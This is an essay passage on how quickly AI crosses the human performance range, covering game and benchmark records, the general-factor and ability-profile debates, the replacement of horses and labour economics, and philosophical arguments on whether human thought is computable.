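*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa 2020) bases its start date for the crossing on private discussions with people who write programs for StarCraft, a real-time strategy game. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Scientific American reported that critics thought the matches unfair, and Korzekwa notes that the comparison depends on whether the program may issue commands faster than a human can. The start date is for the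 original StarCraft, but AlphaStar played StarCraft II, so the crossing spans two games.

The one short crossing, in ImageNet, has the weakest human references. In the ImageNet test, a person or program has five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports scores for five people, the researchers themselves and a few friends, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet, the winning program in 2012, got about 85%, which beat the median but not the best of the five. The top reference is one person who had studied the categories and got 5.1% wrong. A program beat that in 2015, with 4.5% wrong. Nobody labels photographs competitively, and a human champion might have stayed ahead of programs for longer.

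ImageNet is the only case with the pattern that the argument about sudden parity requires, a long period below the human range and a short one inside it. In chess, by contrast, the first complete program seems to have played about as well as a beginner straight away, and its successors then took half a century to pass the best players.

Alexander suggests that this could be because human brains didn't evolve to play chess. He compares a weak player to a child with an expensive gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks. It performs only a few operations a second, however powerful the computer is. If most people play chess in this roundabout way, the worst of them may be close to the worst possible, and the human range will take up most of the scale.

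A task that brains evolved for should then have a narrower human range. Object recognition is one such task, and machines crossed its range in three years. Driving is another, but Alexander's impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers. In the end he leaned towards the view that the human range is enormous, although he found it hard to believe.

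These crossing times measure the range of trained skill more than the range of brains, which is what Yudkowsky's claim is about. A chess beginner and a world champion differ in talent, but also in many years of practice, and a beginner rated 800 could be a brilliant physicist. AI Impacts acknowledges that general intelligence may behave differently for this reason. Trained skill is usually the more useful measure for predicting when a machine will do a job, since employers hire people who have already learned the work.

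### Six months or thirty years

How sudden a crossing looks also depends on which humans the machine is compared with, as Alexander's account of Go shows. In 1997 Handtalk, then the best program, won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone handicap. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Programs took nearly twenty years to get from beating a child with the help of a handicap to beating Lee, but only six months to get from never having beaten a professional in an even game to beating him. Measured from beginner level, the crossing took more than thirty years.

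According to AI Impacts, AI took two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level in the television quiz *Jeopardy!* to beating the champion Ken Jennings in 2011. AI Impacts guesses that crossing the full human range would have taken at least a decade. Chess programs overtook an ordinary grandmaster over fifteen years, less than a third of the time they took to cross the whole range.

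### Crossings by general-purpose models

Board-game programs could do only one thing. Language models have since passed expert baselines in several fields at once, and they seem to have crossed the human range much faster.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these cases. One is GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. When researchers built it in late 2023, people with PhDs in the relevant subject scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves, and the best model scored 39%. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024.

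Two DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems ran for days. A year later, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The olympiad is unusually good evidence because its problems are new each year and the gold-medal result was officially certified. However, the contestants are school pupils, so gold shows parity with the best young competitors, not with professional mathematicians.

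Epoch AI's FrontierMath is harder, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI quotes 98% in its announcement.

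The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) has 43 problems and is part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model could have lost marks on the old version for correct answers, but this can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could score on them, a result of 5% would mean that the best model solved less than a tenth of the sound ones.

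A bigger difficulty is that there is no human score to compare these scores with. Whoever wrote a problem could presumably solve it, but a specialist in one branch of mathematics would probably fail most of the problems from other branches. A model scoring only 30% or 50% may therefore have outperformed every individual mathematician well before September 2026, but we can't tell when from these scores. Models still went from failing nearly all of these problems to solving nearly all of them in fourteen months.

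The human reference points are much better for persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI, and rate it again. Ordinary online workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did. The best performers from a persuasion tournament managed 7.2 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. After about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters returned and reached 9.7 points, but still lost to the AI by 4.1.

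This is a rare direct measurement of a human range. Untrained workers and coached champions were five points apart, and the AI scored nearly five points above the champions. But its lead seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. As in StarCraft, whether the machine is superhuman depends on whether speed counts as part of the skill.

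It did seem to matter in practice, since in a separate experiment the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The researchers come from universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute, not from a company that sells AI models. But they didn't establish when AI first matched the untrained workers, so the result shows how far ahead AI is but not how long it took to cross the human range.

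Forecasting has the fullest recent timeline. In 2023 Schoenegger and Park tested GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions from a live tournament, and it did not do significantly better than giving every question a 50% chance, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). In 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues found that the combined forecasts of twelve language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people.

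The best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, are much harder for machines to match. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report by the developers of an AI forecasting system, claimed parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions, but acknowledged that ForecastBench is relatively easy. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but that AI could pass them by mid-2027 on current projections.

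The gap appears to have closed sooner. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, which it runs. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

These results are independent of the developers but less conclusive than they sound. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likens tournament places to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so has no obvious motive for playing them down. AI has also reached parity only on ordinary questions so far. Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse than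 top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Whether crossings have become faster

Crossings of a year or two near the top of the human range predate large language models. Margondai and colleagues conclude that where models cross an expert baseline, they have repeatedly taken one to two years to get there from well below it. That looks much faster than the decades in the AI Impacts table, but the table measures from beginner level, while Margondai and colleagues measure from "well below expert". From that later starting point, some older crossings were also short. *Jeopardy!* took two or three years, and Go took less than two, from September 2015, when no professional had yet lost an even game to a program, to the defeat of Ke Jie. Chess was slower. At 43 rating points a year, programs would need about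 eight years to climb from a grandmaster's 2500 to Kasparov's peak.

The way researchers now build tests makes the measured crossing start even later. Chess programs could be compared with human players of every standard from the start. But a modern benchmark is useful only if current models do badly on it, so as models master the old tests, researchers write harder ones, usually with experts in mind. By the time a test exists, models have already passed beginners and probably most educated adults, so it measures only the last part of the crossing.

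The arithmetic of benchmarks adds to the effect. By Epoch's formula, if models gain *r* units of capability a year and *a* is the steepness of the benchmark's curve, then

time to climb from 5% to 95% = 2 ln 19 / (*ar*) ≈ 5.9 / (*ar*)

When a test's questions are all about equally hard, scores rise steeply with capability, so models go from failing the test to passing it very quickly, whether the human range is wide or narrow. This may partly explain why FrontierMath Tier 4 scores went from almost zero to almost full marks while Epoch's index of general capability stayed close to its existing trend.

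Selection bias can also make past crossings of the human range look slower than they were. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that people only organise contests between humans and computers where either could win, so nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets. The record therefore tends to leave out tasks in which machines went from useless to unbeatable almost at once, as they presumably did in much of arithmetic. AI Impacts has acknowledged that it didn't investigate arithmetic and that most of its examples are board games.

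Margondai and colleagues have less evidence for their interval of one to two years than "repeatedly" suggests. GPQA fits the interval well. The olympiad fits less well, because a silver medal is already close to the top of the contest, so the year from silver to gold covers only a small part of the human range. In medicine, they cite a system that correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. This is a single result, with no earlier score from which to measure an interval. The physicians were also generalists who had to work without search engines or colleagues, and the study came from researchers affiliated with Microsoft, which built the system. On OpenAI's own test of professional work, human experts still won just over half of the comparisons in 2025, so machines had not yet crossed the human range there.

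The average also leaves out unfinished crossings. The paper quotes a 2026 figure that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Nobody knows how long that crossing will take, so the average can't count it as a slow one. The paper acknowledges contaminated tests and companies that grade their own products. These objections don't undermine its more modest claim that models have quickly passed documented expert scores on a growing number of well-defined tasks.

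Forecasting is better evidence that crossings can now be fast, because the record starts near the bottom of the human range. Answering 50% to every question takes no knowledge, and superforecasters are about the best human forecasters. AI went from the level of constant 50% answers to that of superforecasters in roughly three years. The questions changed along the way. The later systems could also search for news and combine several models, but these are improvements in the machines rather than artifacts of measurement. Still, the ImageNet crossing also took three years, well before today's language models existed. Two short crossings and a handful of long ones, nearly all in games, are too few to establish a trend.

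Yudkowsky has since written that he underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, partly out of youthful idealism. He put it at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. Five years is far longer than the single day in Alexander's illustration, but short compared with the preceding seventy. If he is right, AI's progress through the human range of general intelligence will look more like its progress on ImageNet than in chess. His estimate assumes that a model has a single overall level of intelligence, which is hard to assign to systems that win forecasting tournaments but fail at tasks most people find easy.

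## Parity ability by ability, and what it takes to replace people

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that nothing has a single overall level of intelligence, people included. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of both. Comparing two minds on one goal in one environment is easy. To rank them overall, someone has to list the kinds of goal and environment that count, weight each one and combine the results, but there is no correct list or set of weights. A system that scores 3.56 for intelligence under one scoring model will get quite a different score under another that is about as plausible.

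Using people as the standard doesn't help, in their view, because it favours what our species happens to do well. People learn languages easily and can pick out objects in a cluttered room, but they read slowly, are poor at arithmetic, and quickly forget what they learn. It's also unclear whether eyesight and verbal puzzles belong in one total, though leaving eyesight out would ignore a huge part of human thought.

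Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect broadly capable AI systems to have strengths and weaknesses very unlike ours, without ever being roughly humanlike overall. They conclude that a model can make bizarre mistakes and still have general intelligence, just as people have it despite being fooled by optical illusions, and that a model with a high IQ score may not be able to do much besides IQ tests.

The weights matter only while each side is ahead at something, though. A machine that was better than people at achieving every goal they care about would rank above them however those goals were weighted. The argument therefore undermines the idea of a date when machines reach general human level, but machines could still overtake people at one thing after another until people led at nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt this will happen because they expect people to keep some strengths as long as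 the two architectures differ.

### One number behind many scores

The best reply to them is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73, and it was still 0.68 between tests from different categories.

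Factor analysis takes this further by looking for a few hidden numbers that would account for all the scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied a similar method to 96 model configurations' scores on twelve benchmarks, and the first component explained 79%. Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools, but they didn't form a factor of their own. In people, one component typically explains only 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

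If scores rise and fall together like this, different reasonable sets of weights will rank the models in nearly the same order. The choice of weights then matters much less than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest, at least for comparing models with each other.

Some of the correlation between tests arises only because models improve over time. Later models do better on most tests, so any two tests will correlate, much as shoe size and vocabulary do among children. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the first factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell by about 15 percentage points from 74.5%, so most of it remained. Krakauer compared models within shorter periods and found that one component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks in 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from only four models,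 far too few to show that general ability is splitting into separate abilities.

There may be a smaller second factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one of borderline significance, named after the Claude models because they tend to be good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics. Zhu also found that three factors predicted a model's score on an unseen economic benchmark slightly better than one did, reducing the error by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. But one factor did better when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, takes the sensible view that one number predicts scores well but can't fully describe what a model can do.

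But all these correlations are between models, so they don't measure human parity, which is a comparison with people. By 2025 models had outscored PhDs on the science test GPQA. Margondai and colleagues report that when ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar abstract puzzles, came out in 2025, the best systems scored under 5%, while 62% of recorded human attempts succeeded. A single ability score can't place models above PhDs on the first test and below ordinary people on the second.

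### Scoring each ability against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each ability separately. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a model that reaches the human standard in all ten scores 100.

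| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, meaning that its abilities are at very different levels. It got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories. The memory score is zero because the model doesn't keep learning once its training is finished. Developers partly make up for this by having the model reread long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make models look more general than they are.

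The total has obvious weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. Speed still adds 9 points to its total, though one may doubt that something unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that an average lets strength in one area hide a complete absence in another. The table can also be used to build rival scoring models like the two Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagined. GPT-5 would score 97% if only knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted, but 23% if only storage, retrieval and speed did.

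Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile. The human standard is stricter than it sounds, because 100 points represent mastery of every area tested, and many college-educated adults would presumably score lower. Still, GPT-5 fails the definition under any weights, because the definition requires parity across the full profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this point about the systems tested in 2025.

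### Ten abilities rising at the same pace

An example shows how a jagged profile affects the argument about sudden parity. Suppose a machine has ten abilities, and the human level in each is 100. In year 0 the machine's scores are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and each rises by 5 points a year.

| Year | Abilities at or above human level | Average | Strongest | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 90 | 0 |
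| 2 | 1 | 55 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 95 | 140 | 50 |
| 11 | 5 | 100 | 145 | 55 |
| 18 | 9 | 135 | 180 | 90 |
| 20 | 10 | 145 | 190 | 100 |

The first ability reaches human level in year 2, and another follows every two years. The average reaches 100 in year 11, but nothing notable happens then. At that point the machine is well ahead of people in half of its abilities and well behind in the other half. Someone who checks only whether the machine matches people at everything will see no change until year 20. By then the average is 145, so the first machine to do so is also far better than people at most things.

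The machine's scores on the ten abilities in this example are perfectly correlated over time, so factor analysis would find a single factor that explained all of the variation. Yet the dates of parity are spread over eighteen years. The high correlations between real benchmarks show that abilities improve together, but they are compatible with a very jagged profile, in which abilities reach the human level at different times.

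In practice, abilities improve at different rates, which forecasts of the total score can hide. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the AGI score rose by about 12 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 95 in the second half of 2028. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, similarly gave a 50% chance of a model scoring 95 or more by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI arrives in 2028").

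But eleven of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained came from knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which now have only one point left to gain between them. The other seven abilities gained 19 points and still need 42. At the same pace, that would take a little over five years, which moves the date for full marks to about the end of 2030. Even this estimate is too simple, because storage, retrieval and speed didn't improve at all between the two models, so they have no trend to extend. Khoja thinks storage needs a research breakthrough and that ordinary engineering will be enough for the rest.

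Weak abilities can also catch up very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into a game it has never seen, with no instructions, and people solve essentially all of the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. The same model scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores suggest that mastering unfamiliar games hasn't made the model dependable at office work, but they aren't a profile of the model's relative strengths, because the tests differ in difficulty and the last two come without human scores.

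Replacing people at work takes more than matching their abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish the two, using "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They say their score doesn't directly predict automation.

### What happened to the horses

The replacement of horses is complete, so Jones's first story can be checked against historical records. His figure of 25 million in 1920 is right if it includes mules, since the US agricultural census counted 19.8 million horses and 5.4 million mules on farms that year. The table gives rounded census and Department of Agriculture figures for the following decades.

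| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Per 100 people | Tractors on farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 24 | 0.25 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 15 | 0.9 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 11 | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 5 | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | About 3 million | 1.7 | 4.7 million |

The number of horses fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950, not by the 90% that Jones gives. Readers of the talk describe his chart as showing horses per person. That measure fell faster because the population was growing, but still by only about two thirds. Jones also says that 93% of the 25 million horses had disappeared "not very long after" 1920. That percentage matches the fall in horses per person over the forty years from 1920 to 1960.

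The decline wasn't especially sudden either. The number of animals fell by roughly five or six million in each of these four decades. The percentage lost per decade grew from 25% in the 1920s to about 60% in the 1950s because the same loss came out of a shrinking total. The decline was slow partly because a working horse can live for twenty years or more, so a farmer who stopped breeding horses might keep the old ones for a long time. Farmers therefore decided to do without horses earlier than the count suggests.

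Machines also replaced horses one kind of work at a time. Electric trams took over from horse-drawn streetcars in American cities in the 1890s, and motor vehicles then took most of the delivery work. On farms, early petrol tractors were good at ploughing and at driving machinery through a belt. They were much less useful for weeding between rows of growing maize or cotton until 1924, when International Harvester introduced the Farmall, a tractor built high enough to pass over the plants. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, describe a long transition in which farms used tractors and horses side by side. They also stress that horses became cheaper as tractors reduced demand for them, which gave farmers a reason to keep them a little longer.

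*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) examines why tractors took from 1910 to 1960 to spread. It finds that a simple model of farmers comparing costs reproduces the actual pace, without the ignorance or resistance often used to explain such delays. Tractors kept improving, which made them worth buying on more farms but also gave some farmers a reason to wait. Wages mattered more. Horses needed more human labour for the same work, so they became uneconomic only as labour became expensive, and farm wages fell sharply in the early 1930s before rising steeply during the Second World War. The purchase price also mattered, and Ford cut the price of its Fordson tractor to $395 in 1922, but even a cheap tractor was a poor buy for a farmer who still needed horses for weeding.

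So the horse is a poor example of sudden replacement in general, but it may be a better example of it on a single farm. As long as one important job required horses, the farmer had to feed a team all year and might as well use it for other jobs too. Once a tractor could do the last job that required horses, the farmer could get rid of the whole team. The ten abilities follow the same pattern, with most of the change coming only when AI reaches parity on the last one.

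### When a bottleneck protects a job

Economists would call the weeding a bottleneck, a task that holds up the rest of the work until somebody or something does it. Suppose a machine takes over tasks that used to fill a share *s* of a worker's time and does them *k* times as fast, while the worker does the remainder at the old speed. Then

output per worker, relative to before = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

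If a machine does 90% of a job instantly, output rises tenfold and no further. The worker is still essential, and the remaining tenth of the job may become very valuable because it now limits output. Steam power had a similar effect on horses in the nineteenth century, because railways brought more goods to the stations and horses had to cart them away.

Software currently appears to follow this pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). By the formula, making coding 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work. That share is believable, since people also have to decide what to build, review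 and test the code, and deal with users. The calculation doesn't prove that bottlenecks are the cause. Programmers may also be writing more code than they need because it now takes less effort, and the calculation uses 180%, which is the top of the range.

The length of a job can be a bottleneck too. Margondai and colleagues, citing Stanford's 2025 AI Index, report a comparison on research engineering in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Today's agents are stronger, so people probably take longer to pull ahead now. But an employer needs the work finished, and if an agent does well only for the first two hours, a person still has to do the rest.

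This protection can fail in several ways. Machines may become able to do the last task, as the Farmall did. Employers may redesign the work so that nobody needs to do that task, as online shops did away with cashiers without automating the till. And even if the bottleneck task still needs people, it may need fewer of them. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds up only if customers want ten times as much. If they want only twice as much, four fifths of the jobs disappear, even though machines have never reached parity on the whole job.

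### When comparative advantage keeps people in work

The other reason parity need not mean replacement is what economists call comparative advantage, which applies even if machines are better at every task. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or settle 20 complaints in an hour, and a person can manage only one of either. For each complaint settled, the machine gives up five reports, while the person gives up one. If machine time is scarce, it makes sense for the machine to write reports and the person to settle complaints. For the same reason, a country can gain from trade with another that is better at making everything.

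A person can keep a comparative advantage over a machine and still earn too little to live on. If reports sell for $4 each, an hour of machine time is worth $400, and each complaint the machine settles takes $20 worth of that time. An employer could then pay a person who settles one complaint an hour up to $20 an hour. But if companies build machines until an hour of machine time costs only $2, a machine can settle a complaint for ten cents, and nobody will pay the person more than ten cents an hour to do the same work.

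Comparative advantage therefore protects people only while computing power is scarce compared with the useful things it could do. It also fails if supervising a person or correcting their mistakes costs more than the work is worth. Horses met the first limit. There was presumably always some odd job for which a horse was the least wasteful choice, but by 1960 most horses' work was worth less than their feed and the time of whoever looked after them. Unlike horses, people can retrain, own machines and vote for a share of the proceeds. Those differences may well decide how people live after losing a job to a machine, but they don't make the machine any worse at the job.

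### What employers have done so far

Workplace surveys show AI spreading much more slowly than its test scores have risen. The share of US firms that report using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). Both figures come from the same Census Bureau question, which makes them comparable, since a change of wording could easily have moved the result by four points. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI in about 2031. But a firm that answers yes may have anything from one employee drafting emails to a whole department run by agents, so the depth of use may be changing faster than the count of firms. Margondai and colleagues cite another survey, in which 21% of US workers said in late 2025 that they did at least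 some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier.

The clearest sign of lost jobs is among young workers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers, according to an August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen to their "Canaries" study. The update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so even the researchers best known for finding an effect don't claim that it extends to workers in general. The effect could plausibly start with junior staff because they tend to get the small, well-specified tasks that models do best, while their seniors decide what needs doing and check the results.

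The main rival explanation is interest rates. US rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in those companies, and firms that want to shrink often start by not hiring graduates. The first version of the study, in 2025, compared workers within the same firm, which rules out a shock that hits everyone in the firm equally, but not one that falls mainly on juniors in certain occupations. Timing helps somewhat to distinguish the two explanations, because rates began to fall in September 2024 while the gap appears to have grown, from 13% in the first version to 19% now. If cheaper borrowing revives junior hiring in other occupations but not in the exposed ones, the evidence that AI is responsible will be much stronger.

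## Whether human thought can be computed

The argument for sudden parity depends on both what machines have done so far and what they could ever do. Some believers in a secret sauce think human thought is more than computation, so no machine could ever match people at everything.

### Chalmers's case that machines can match people

The philosopher David Chalmers argued the opposite in *The Singularity* (2010). He has three premises, of which only the first two are needed for human parity. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, the second is that AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon afterwards, and the third is that soon after that there will be AI as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, provided that no disaster, ban or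 loss of interest gets in the way.

Chalmers expects human-level AI mainly because engineers could emulate a brain, which means simulating its internal workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its owner's behaviour. Every organ of the body seems to be a machine, in the sense that its parts obey physical laws, and the brain is presumably one too. Given enough computing power, a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, so a simulated brain would behave much like the original. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour here, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the simulation would have a mind.

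Chalmers thinks the most serious way to resist this is to say that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. He finds little evidence for that but doesn't regard the matter as settled. Other critics accept that the brain is physical but deny that it works like a computer. Chalmers replies that human-level AI wouldn't have to be a computer in the ordinary sense. If brains use some unusual physical process, engineers could in principle build devices that use it too.

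Chalmers's other reason is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows how lucky evolution was. Even if evolution fails to produce intelligence on nearly every planet, we would still find ourselves on one where it succeeded. Chalmers concedes that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to duplicate.

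Chalmers made the argument in terms of a single scale of intelligence, but the argument doesn't depend on one. Someone who doubts there is such a scale, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do, can substitute a particular ability such as programming. The question is then whether people can build machines that program better than people do, and whether the other abilities we care about improve along with programming.

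### Room above the human level

A method that produces a human-level machine won't necessarily produce a more intelligent one. Making a brain emulation more accurate, for example, only makes it more like the person it copies. But engineers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so Chalmers expects most other routes to human-level AI to lead beyond human level. Human intelligence would be a ceiling only if it were already close to the limit of what is possible, and it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach that limit so recently.

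The physical limits on brains also suggest that intelligence greater than ours is possible. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, whereas a computer can fill a building. A brain runs on about 20 watts because our ancestors had to find the food to power it. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at a little over 100 metres a second, while light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, over a million times as fast.

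These comparisons show that machines can be larger and faster than brains and use more power, but not that they would be more intelligent. Speed is the easiest of these advantages to use. An emulated brain running a thousand times as fast as the original would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Chalmers doesn't count this as greater intelligence, since the original could have had the same thoughts eventually, but the emulation would outperform the original when time is limited.

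Gains in intelligence might also run into diminishing returns. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% improvement in one generation of machines leads to a 5% improvement in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains would never exceed about 21%. Machines would still surpass the human level, but they would be nowhere near as far above us as we are above mice.

All of this supports the claim that some machine could match people, not that larger language models will. A language model doesn't simulate anyone's neurons, so the emulation argument doesn't apply to it. Chalmers leaves open several ways to build a machine that matches people, including machine learning and artificial evolution, and observes that one method after another has inspired optimistic predictions and then disappointment. Someone could accept his argument and still think that present methods can't produce such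 a machine. And if language models stopped improving, that wouldn't be evidence that human thought is uncomputable.

### Turing's answers to two old objections

Only a few computers existed when the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered claims that machines could never think. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of typed conversation.

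One of the objections Turing considered comes from mathematics. He had proved in the 1930s that for any digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, there are questions it must answer wrongly or not at all. Suppose a machine M answers yes-or-no questions about other machines. An engineer builds a machine X that gets M's answer to the question "Will X ever answer yes to anything?" and then does the opposite. If M answers yes, X stays silent forever. If M answers no, X answers yes to the next question it gets. M can avoid being wrong about X only by never answering.

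Turing replied that nobody had proved people free of such limits. A person who must answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" cannot answer correctly either. He also pointed out that nobody can beat all machines at once. Anyone who catches M out has beaten only M, and another machine might answer the question about X correctly.

The other objection comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She thought it could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing thought her conclusion was fair given the evidence she had, but that it didn't follow for machines in general. The Engine's design was universal, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns.

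Some people restate Lovelace's objection as the claim that a machine can never surprise us. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't properly worked out what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Modern language models strengthen his reply, since their developers don't write the rules that the trained network follows and often can't predict what it will do.

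### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas made a more ambitious version of the mathematical objection in *Minds, machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in two books (1989 and 1994). Both men start from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

A formal system is a set of axioms and a set of rules, exact enough for a machine to apply, for deriving further statements. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its denial. For any consistent formal system S that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers that is true if and only if S contains no proof of G.

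Suppose S contained a proof of G. The arithmetic needed to check a proof is simple enough to carry out in S, so one could also prove in S that a proof of G exists, which amounts to the denial of G. S would then contain proofs of both G and its denial, which is impossible if S is consistent. So S contains no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

Lucas's argument uses this result as follows.

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so the statements it can produce are the theorems of some formal system S.
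2. If S is consistent, the machine can't produce its Gödel sentence, G.
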